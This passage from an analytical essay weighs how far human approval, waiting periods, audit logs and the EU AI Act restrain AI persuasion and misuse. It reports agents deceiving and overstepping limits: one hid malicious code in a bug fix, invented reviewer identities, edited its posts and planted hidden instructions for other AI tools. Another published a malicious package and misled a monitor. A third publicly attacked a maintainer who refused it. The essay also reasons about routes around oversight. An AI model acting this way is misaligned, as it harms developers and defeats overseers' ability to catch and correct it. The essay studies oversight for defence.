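Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 59 words halfway through, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 59)/0.5, or 43 words. By the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

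Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

The most likely explanation is the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and humans. People also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on how well it argued and on how much it taught them, but only about 7 points lower on how understood they felt.

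Limiting an AI's volume and pace weakens its influence, but the slowed AI still persuaded people as well as coached debating champions did. By a rough calculation, it moved them by about 10 points. An approver who faces that level of persuasion on every request is hardly safe.

The test also imposed the delay and the length limit together, so it cannot show whether the delay alone would have helped. Rules requiring approval usually add a delay but don't limit length, so an AI that has to wait six hours for the engineer can still attach a forty-page report to its request. If the number of claims persuades people, limiting length should help more than the delay.

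Limiting length would also make checking more practical. At five minutes per claim, checking 37 claims takes about three hours, and checking 12 takes one hour. The engineer cannot rely on her sense of whether the AI is lying instead, because in the experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

A company could go further and allow the AI only a written request, with no conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, found that conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive than a single message with one model and 52 per cent more with another. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten divisive issues. Texts by GPT-4, an older model, changed attitudes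 no more than neutral texts did, but training a much smaller model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive by 0.3 standard deviations. Limiting the AI to a written request therefore offers less protection if someone has trained it to persuade.

### How far this carries over to approvers

A shift of 14 points on an agreement scale does not always lead someone to approve a proposal. It takes someone from 40 to 54, past the midpoint, but leaves someone who began at 10 firmly opposed. The effect on *q*, the share of harmful proposals that the approver accepts, therefore depends on how many approvers start out close to agreeing.

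The participants also had little reason to resist persuasion, since being wrong about a policy had no consequences for them. The donation experiment involved real money, but at most £1. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with an AI adviser or a human adviser, or had no adviser. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the three groups. The most likely reason the two experiments had different results is that Hackenburg's AI was trying to raise as much money as possible, while Maier's was there to advise. An approver's trust in an AI may therefore do little harm until the AI has an aim of its own.

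People choosing a pension portfolio also resisted an AI's advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) studied 400 people and found that adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made no clear difference to how closely they followed it. People who started further from the recommendation ended further from it by almost the same distance, which suggests that most of them moved little.

Experience helps to some extent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When an AI suggested the wrong answer, the tutors got it wrong 66 per cent of the time and the others 75.5 per cent. Doctors did much better in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). When the AI wrongly disagreed with a doctor's first diagnosis, the doctor switched to the AI's diagnosis 26 per cent of the time if they had high trust in the AI, and 8 per cent otherwise.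 But this AI gave only a diagnosis and a confidence level, and could not argue.

Higher stakes may not make people any harder for AI to persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people are easier to persuade in experiments because they have little to lose. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Some were told that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while others were told that it was life-threatening and that £4.50 was at risk. The second group took longer over each case but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

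Johnson also looked at cases where a person had first been right and the AI was wrong. People who took longer were much more likely to keep their correct answer when the stakes were low, but Johnson's estimates imply that taking longer made no difference when the stakes were high. He suggests that people under pressure may defer because they find it hard to confirm their own judgement. The study is small, and risking a few pounds is very different from risking an engineering career. It also doesn't test a compulsory wait, because people chose how long to take and probably spent more time on difficult cases.

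An approver will usually work with the AI for much longer than 14 minutes. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another knew the person's answers to a survey, and a third started fresh each day. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated contact than on what it knew about the person. Wiping the AI's memory every night might therefore do little to stop an approver from feeling close to it.

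Five days is still short compared with the months Rushing's politician spends with an adviser. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations with an AI that tried to persuade them. Researchers could use the dataset to test whether the effects build up. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations, spoken persuasion and face-to-face persuasion among the questions they have not answered.

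Their experiments leave out control over the approver's other information, another advantage that Rushing gives the AI. Participants could have heard the opposite view the same evening, and the AI could not filter their messages or talk to their colleagues. The results therefore probably overstate how easily a chat would sway a careful approver and understate how much a trusted assistant could sway one over a year.

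### How long persuasion lasts

A cooling-off period would work by itself if persuasion wore off quickly. Most of it does wear off, but over weeks or months.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the first three experiments for their views again, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

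More of the effect survives over shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36 to 42 per cent remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was no smaller after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found the same for a conversation meant to make 400 people more aware of the limits of their knowledge.

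If about 39 per cent of an effect is left after 30 days and it fades at a constant rate, it loses roughly 3 per cent a day. A week's wait would then remove about a fifth of the effect, and the six hours until the manager arrives at the substation would remove less than 1 per cent. The rate probably isn't constant, since that would leave almost nothing after ten months, so the effect may fade faster in the first days. Even so, an approver who waits overnight will probably still be persuaded the next morning.

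An AI that advises her every day can also renew the effect before it fades. If she signs something that nobody can undo while she is still persuaded, it won't help that the effect fades later.

### Pauses and forced thinking

The pauses researchers have tested are much shorter than a night. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to answer science questions with an AI's help and to rate their trust in it after every question. Whenever someone's trust rose above 8 out of 10, the software made them wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's next answer before they could decide. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who could decide at once.

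Another ten-second delay had little effect. When trust was low, the software showed a message saying the AI was thinking, then revealed the answer. The researchers hoped this would make people more willing to accept correct advice.

A delay before the answer may even make bad advice look better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked with an AI that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start replying. They rated replies that came after 2 seconds as less thoughtful and less useful, and many took a longer delay as a sign of deliberation. The study measured opinions of the replies, not whether people followed them. Still, it suggests that an approver's waiting time should begin once she has the recommendation. If the AI appears to deliberate for an hour first, she may give its conclusion more weight than it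 deserves.

Giving people a reason for doubt can also work. In another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, people got help from a real language model, and the software added an argument for a different answer when their trust was high. Acceptance of wrong advice at those moments fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent. Showing counter-arguments every time was less effective, and with an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than with none. People had to report their own trust, because the researchers could not reliably infer it from behaviour. The model also supplied the counter-arguments to its own advice, which would be unwise with an AI that might be deceiving the approver.

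*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that people had to answer before accepting an AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without making the task more tiring. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. But participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so asking approvers which checks they like is a poor way for an organisation to choose them.

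These assistants were honest but sometimes made mistakes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether forcing people to think protects them from an AI that manipulates them over a whole conversation, and their own test was inconclusive.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, distinguish friction that only frustrates people, such as a slow system, from friction that makes them think. They propose showing users where several AI systems disagree, so that users have to judge between them. They have not tested this proposal, but the experiments above fit the distinction fairly well.

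### When a longer wait is worth it

None of these experiments tested a wait of hours or days. The argument for waiting that long depends mainly on what other people can find out in the meantime.

Suppose one in 20 of the AI's requests to switch off a relay is false, and the engineer would sign 80 per cent of the false ones. Switching off a working relay causes €200,000 of damage on average. During the wait, there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that a technician or another instrument exposes a false request. The first hour then saves, on average,

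0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 × €200,000 = €800.

Waiting an hour also has a cost, because 95 per cent of the requests are genuine. If a faulty relay costs customers €100 an hour, each hour of waiting costs €95 on average. Each further hour saves 10 per cent less than the one before, since the evidence may already have turned up. Waiting is worthwhile for 21 hours, after which another hour would save less than €95.

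If nobody is looking for evidence, the 10 per cent falls to zero and the wait saves nothing. The engineer signs the same false request a day later, as people who think the final say becomes empty would predict. A company that imposes a waiting period should therefore decide who will check what during it. For example, a colleague who hasn't spoken to the AI could read the request.

Waiting also gives people time to see whether earlier advice was right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, that kind of feedback made students warier of a bad assistant. If the AI had a different relay switched off last week, the engineer could find out whether that one was really faulty before she signs again. A wait can also expose an invented deadline. If the AI warned at 2 a.m. that the transformer would fail by four and it is still running at eight, she has reason to trust the AI's warnings less.

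The AI should not be able to send more arguments during the wait. If it can add ten claims an hour, the engineer may face a stronger case in the morning than she did at night. The company could let new measurements through but hold back further arguments until she has decided.

Waiting does harm when the damage from doing nothing grows faster than the evidence comes in. If a faulty relay cost €1,000 an hour instead of €100, the first hour of waiting would cost €950 and save only €800.

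A fast cyberattack is a more extreme case. Suppose malicious software infects another of the company's computers every ten seconds, and the AI asks to disconnect the infected ones. If it takes 15 minutes to wake a manager and explain the situation, the software infects 90 more computers. The manager would probably approve anyway, so the right to refuse adds almost no protection.

The company could approve a narrow, easily reversed response in advance. For example, it might let the AI disconnect an infected office computer for an hour without asking. A person would still have to approve a longer disconnection or any action against the suspected attacker, since a counterattack on the wrong country would be hard to reverse.

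With such an exception, an AI could avoid approval by reporting an attack that isn't happening. An outside attacker could also fake an intrusion so that the AI shuts down healthy computers. The alarm that activates the emergency rule should therefore come from a system the AI cannot control, and the rule should limit how many computers the AI can disconnect before a human has to decide.

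## Whether needing approval forces an AI into the open

A waiting period helps only if someone learns something during it, which depends on how much of the AI's activity other people can see. Defenders of the final say expect them to see a lot, because an AI that cannot act alone has to ask someone, and people other than the one asked can often see the request or inspect it later. In 2026 several AI agents tried to get real people to accept their work, and these few cases offer a test of that expectation.

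### An agent that needed a maintainer

The most serious case appears in *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did 43 of the runs and took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

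In *UK Cyber Test*, Sarah Gooding of the security company Socket relays more detail from AISI's technical report. The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for words from the fictional exercise and found a real open-source software project that happened to match. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes. The project had nothing to do with AISI, but the agent wrongly concluded that getting code into it would open a way into the simulated network.

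Only the project's maintainers, the people who look after it, could accept a change. The agent therefore proposed a plausible bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. It did some of this in public on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and some in private messages. The agent also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools, which might have run the malicious code without a human deciding to.

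A GitHub user outside the project became suspicious, tested the code in an isolated environment and publicly warned that it was malicious. The agent denied this. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it safe, and it timed the comments so that the two accounts would seem unrelated. It edited its earlier posts to look harmless, said the malicious code was a development accident, and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

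AISI did not know about any of this until the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The agent had been using that network to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped every run within about an hour and later reviewed all 122. It found no resulting real-world harm.

The agent's need for approval contributed to both discoveries. The proposal was public because the project accepts changes in public, so a stranger could test the code before the maintainer decided. The need for approval led less directly to the traffic alert. The agent was disguising its connection to keep using GitHub, where it had to make its case. With direct access to the project, it might not have needed GitHub accounts, invented reviewers or a disguise.

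But the agent also acted out of public view, sending the maintainers five file transfers under false names. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. If one of those messages had persuaded a maintainer, other people would have seen the acceptance on GitHub but not what led to it. Even the public record could change, since the agent was able to edit its own posts. Its edits came too late to help, because the outsider had already run the code and AISI had transcripts that the edits did not change.

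Other agents in the exercise communicated with one another through public pages. One offered to cooperate and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. AISI learned of these messages by reviewing the runs, not because they were on a public website.

### How much the test conditions matter

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules.

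The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under such conditions (Willison, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier read the instructions AISI had published and concluded, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models seem to have found loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

These objections are good reasons not to infer how often an AI would try this in ordinary use. AISI says it cannot tell how often this would happen, or how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It also says that faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions acted the same way. In the earlier notation, the objections mainly concern *a*, the chance that an AI attempts something harmful, and matter less to *q*, the chance that the approver wrongly consents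 once it has tried.

On *q*, the result is only just encouraging. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because vigilant people stopped the agents where no technical barrier would reliably have done so. The outsider had no duty to look at the proposal, and a project with fewer readers might have had no such person. The maintainer then had to keep refusing while the agent manufactured support for its own code.

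### A route without an approver

On 30 July, five days before AISI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a case in which the same model, Mythos 5, needed nobody's approval. During another security exercise, it published a malicious package, a bundle of ready-made code, on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

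PyPI required an account, but no human had to review the package. To get the account, the model looked for an email address, then for a phone number to register one, and then for money to pay for the number, before it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security software removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One was an automated scanner at a security company, which installs new packages to check them for malicious code. Through the scanner, the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

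As Gooding points out, a person caught the malicious code in AISI's exercise, while automated scanners installed the package before anyone could step in. A defender of the final say would predict this difference, because the maintainer could refuse the code before it reached any users, whereas PyPI could only remove the package after it had started to spread.

The package was in a public registry, though, and automated software found it within an hour. Connecting the events to the AI took much longer. Anthropic found its three incidents only on 23 and 24 July, when a report of a similar incident at OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 old runs. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

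The two cases differ in too many ways besides the presence of an approver to serve as a controlled comparison. One agent had internet access by design, and the other had been told it had none. They also had different instructions, targets and obstacles. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the circumstances and control failures in the recent incidents were so different that treating them as one would lead to the wrong remedy.

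Even if everything else had been equal, the comparison would include only one trial of each kind. If an approver made no difference and both kinds of attack succeeded half the time, the attack that needs approval would still fail while the direct one succeeded in one pair out of four. The comparison may also have a selection problem, since it would leave out an agent that won approval without anyone noticing.

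Someone could run a fairer test by giving the same agent the same simulated task many times, with an approver in half the runs. Anthropic already uses simulations to compare models. In one based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. If an approver reduced the rate of harm that much, 20 runs with an approver and 20 without would very probably be enough to detect the difference.

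### Pressure after a refusal

An agent may also seek publicity, because public criticism can pressure an approver. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. He cited a requirement that contributions come from people, according to a report from The Register included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026). The agent then published a blog post about him that accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

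Shambaugh's right to refuse covered only the code. The agent needed no permission to research him or publish what it wrote, so his refusal protected matplotlib's users but not him. An approver who expects this treatment has a reason to give in, which would raise *q*.

It is uncertain how far a human directed the attack. The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. In a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Day to day, the operator had sent the agent only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". In one line of the statement, the operator literally admits to telling the agent what to say, but the rest of the sentence suggests that the operator left out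 a "not".

The operator had also given the agent a personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Either the operator or the agent may have written those lines, since the agent could edit the file. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without instruction or review, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an AI. He bases the first figure partly on the speed of the work and partly on its timing, since the code change, the attack and a later apology all fell within one unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity. But nobody could check the operator's story against full activity logs, and the operator never explained why the agent was left running for six days after the attack. Some journalists were more sceptical, and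 Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* suggested that people alarmed by such stories were being a little credulous.

The agent's post was public, but readers could learn little from it about who was responsible. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports Shambaugh's estimate that roughly a quarter of commenters sided with the agent.

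### Useful work from an unknown author

Another agent, "Kai Gritun", attracted attention that month by offering to help with PouchDB, a database program. It emailed the program's maintainer, Nolan Lawson, who works for Socket, and introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent. It said that at least six of its changes had already been accepted into OpenClaw, an open-source program for running such agents. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports Socket's concern that agents could build a reputation this way and someone could later use it to attack important software.

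Lawson learned from the email that he was dealing with an AI. The people who accepted its earlier contributions may not have known. They could read every line of code it proposed, and judging by the code alone, they may have been right to accept it. Socket worries that a maintainer who later sees a familiar name with a good record will check less carefully. Rushing's politician has the same problem with an adviser whose first several hundred claims were true.

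Projects can require contributors to disclose AI use. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, has such a rule. But after an incident there, LinuxSecurity observed that a policy cannot force people to be honest or verify that a human really reviewed an AI's suggestion. A dishonest agent could leave out the disclosure.

### What a visible failure is worth

The strongest argument for forcing an AI into the open is that it can keep trying to get a harmful proposal approved if nobody learns from its failures. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of approval, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the AI has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

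Now suppose each failure has a 30 per cent chance of ending the campaign, because someone recognises what the AI is doing and shuts it down. The first attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time. It fails and ends the campaign 27 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 63 per cent the AI tries again under the same conditions. More generally, if *w* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failure ends the campaign, the AI eventually succeeds with probability

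*w*/(*w* + (1 − *w*) × *d*).

Here that is 0.1/0.37, or 27 per cent, however many attempts the AI is prepared to make. The approver still wrongly accepts one proposal in ten, so the whole improvement from 88 to 27 per cent comes from what happens after she refuses. The chance that a refusal fails to prevent the harm (*r* in the earlier notation) falls from about 0.86 to 0.19.

This benefit shrinks quickly if people have no time to investigate failures. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that autonomous agents are flooding maintainers with security reports that lack specifics and often describe no real error. These volunteers were already struggling to keep up. Suppose they can investigate only one in three of the proposals they reject. The chance that a failure ends the campaign then drops from 30 to 10 per cent, and the AI's chance of success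 within 20 attempts rises to about 52 per cent, even though the proposals are as public as before.

"Ending the campaign" also has to mean stopping the AI, and closing one of its accounts may not do that. The agent in AISI's exercise considered changing identity when people challenged it. If it had, the next maintainer might not have known that anyone had refused it before. An agent can also spread its attempts across 20 projects whose maintainers don't tell each other about them, which brings the figure back to 88 per cent.

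Several agents working in parallel cause a similar problem. If five agents each have a 27 per cent chance of succeeding, and stopping one does not affect the others, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. People who discover a malicious proposal therefore need a way to warn other possible targets and whoever runs the agents. Warning the operator was easy in AISI's case, because AISI ran the agents itself and could stop them all.

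The calculation also assumes that the AI keeps using the same kind of channel. If visible failures get the AI shut down, it does better to use a channel where nobody sees its failures.

### What other people cannot see

Private advice is one such route. At the electricity company, the manager can read the request to disable the relay, but he does not normally see the AI's conversations with the engineer. Over several weeks, the AI might have told her that the substation technicians were careless, so that she no longer thinks of phoning them, and nothing in the request would show this.

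The company could keep the conversations, and the law may require it to keep some of them, but somebody has to read them. Anthropic's experience suggests this is hard. Its July search missed a set of runs that contained a fourth incident, according to a later reassessment (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic had Claude read. A person reading one per minute for 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years. AISI had a smaller task. It had scanned around 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

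Omissions are harder to find, even in a complete transcript. Suppose the hospital director's AI reads 60 bids for the patient-record system and shortlists three, leaving out the best. An inspector who reads the whole conversation sees a sensible discussion of three bids. To find the missing one, he has to search the other 57. If he has time to read ten at random, he has about an 18 per cent chance of including it, and he still has to recognise that it is better. The outsider who tested the malicious code had an easier job because the code was available to run.

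Framing can mislead even a reader who has all the facts. The closest real evidence comes from Anthropic's reassessment of the PyPI incident. In July, Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, because the model had written this in its reasoning. Anthropic later decided that this did not justify such a strong claim. The model had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real and had interpreted it in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence of its actions, but the model's account of its situation had influenced the first investigation.

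The reasoning in the PyPI incident also misled a monitoring program that Anthropic was testing, which reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The program accepted that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed, so it missed the incident, though it caught the others in the test. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Observation may therefore make an AI's explanations less frank, although this finding comes from one model in one unusual situation.

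One remedy is for a reviewer to judge an AI's actions without seeing its explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This works for an agent that uploads files, because a reviewer can examine the upload without reading why the agent thought it was harmless. It is much less useful for an adviser that influences people through its explanations, because without them the reviewer has only the approver's decision and what happened afterwards to examine.

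## Whether records and legal responsibility restrain influence

Whether the electricity company can find out why its engineer agreed to disable the relay depends on what somebody recorded at the time, and may also depend on whether she expected to be asked. People often use "accountability" for both audit trails and legal responsibility, but the two protect against influence in different ways. An audit trail records who proposed, advised, approved and did what, so others can discover influence after the decision. Legal responsibility gives the approver a reason to look for it before she signs, because she could lose money or her job over a bad approval.

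The AI loses nothing when a court punishes the engineer, so her liability restrains the AI only if she checks or refuses its suggestions more often as a result. An audit trail can affect the AI more directly, because people who find manipulation in it may shut the AI down. An AI that expects this has a reason to behave well, but also a reason to steer people in ways the trail doesn't record.

The two protections strengthen each other. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, and suppose a careful check lowers *q*, the chance that the engineer accepts a harmful one, from *q*₀ to *q*₁. Let *t* be the chance that someone traces the harm to her approval, *L* what she then loses, and *c* what the check costs her. Checking pays for her when

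*h* × (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *t* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one request in 200 is harmful, a check lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.2, and ten minutes of her time are worth €10 to her. If a good audit trail makes *t* 0.5, she has a reason to check once she stands to lose more than about €5,700. If poor records make *t* 0.05, that threshold rises to about €57,000. Trust in the AI has the same effect. If the records are good but she believes only one request in 2,000 is harmful, the threshold is again about €57,000.

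### What a bare signature leaves out

A signed approval form looks the same whether the engineer spent an hour on the request or ten seconds. Suppose an auditor thinks that the AI steered one approval in ten. If every approval is signed, a signature doesn't help him judge whether the AI steered that approval, and he should still put the chance at 10 per cent.

Suppose the software also records whether the approver opened the underlying data. If 80 per cent of steered approvers never open it, compared with 20 per cent of the others, an approval given without opening the data has about a 31 per cent chance of having been steered. This doesn't prove that any particular decision was steered, but the auditor can use it to decide which approvals to check first.

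For the hospital director choosing a patient-record system, a useful record would contain at least the following:

| What to record | What an inspector could find out |
|---|---|
| The advice as she saw it, including the conversation | Whether the AI exaggerated, pressed her or gave a false deadline |
| The evidence she saw, and the evidence the AI had but did not pass on | Whether the AI left out a better bid |
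| Her decision and its time | Whether she decided before she could have read the bids |
| Her reasons, in her own words | Whether she had any reason beyond the AI's recommendation |

Evidence that the AI withholds is the hardest to record. Even with a log of every file the AI opened, an inspector would have to search the 57 bids it left off the shortlist. He could work much faster if the AI had to give a one-line reason for each exclusion when it made the shortlist. A reason such as "Price above the limit" takes perhaps two minutes to check, so at that rate he could check all 57 in under two hours. The reasons given by the person who chose from the shortlist are of little use if the AI drafted them.

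Who controls the record also matters. The AI should not be able to alter it. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, the agent edited its own posts. The only copy should not be held by the AI's supplier, which has commercial ties to some of the bidders, or by the director, who might prefer that nobody saw how quickly she signed. Separate software could write the record and send a copy to an auditor who needs nobody's permission to read it.

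Someone must also be able to act on what the log contains. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It wants them to be able to show who the reviewer is, what she may decide, what should make her intervene and whom she then calls.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The substation AI might well count as high-risk, but the hospital's purchasing AI does not obviously fit any of these categories.

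The logging duty is fairly general. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not expressly require a log of what the approver saw, what the AI left out or why she agreed.

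The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names as a particular concern where the AI makes recommendations for humans to decide on. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border authorities.

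Awareness is a modest requirement, and in the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explaining an AI's tricks in advance had no significant effect on how many people resisted them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* says the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the AI's developer can do little if the electricity company gives its engineer one hour for 60 requests. Regulators will also struggle to tell whether anyone has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is a challenge to define when oversight is truly effective, or when an overseer has recognised her own bias.

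The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. When a system in one of the listed areas helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so.

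The deployer must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to reveal slow influence. If a deployer had kept logs for only six months in the case of the relay that went untested for two years, it would have lost the first eighteen months of evidence. The duty covers only logs the deployer controls. If the supplier keeps them on its own servers, the deployer may have to ask the supplier for evidence against the supplier's own product.

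None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

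### Twenty years at the Post Office

The British Post Office scandal shows how little a record protects people who cannot access it. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

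Fujitsu, the supplier, had a log of known errors in the system, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. The sub-postmasters could not see the log, and the Post Office denied for years that remote changes were possible. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held that evidence.

The Horizon scandal came out mainly because 555 people, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together and obtained the error log. In December 2019, 20 years after Horizon was introduced, the High Court made the first ruling against the system, finding that its faults could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. A public inquiry then questioned executives, lawyers and engineers. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in May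 2024, nearly 25 years after Horizon was introduced and a few months after a television drama had made the scandal famous.

Horizon was not an AI, had no aim of its own and never argued with anyone. An AI that did argue might have kept people's trust for longer. Still, the case offers evidence both for and against relying on records as a restraint. Without the error log, the sub-postmasters might never have won, but the log existed during the prosecutions and did not stop them. Some of those convicted went to prison, and some died before anyone cleared their names.

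Legal responsibility made matters worse because the Post Office held the sub-postmasters liable for losses in accounts they could not fully inspect. For a long time, the people who could inspect the system had little reason to fear consequences.

### Whether having to answer makes people check

The case for the engineer's liability assumes that people check an AI more carefully when they expect to justify themselves. Experiments give this some support. In a 2000 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than those who did not.

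Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had tested professional airline pilots in a flight simulator two years earlier, but telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel responsible.

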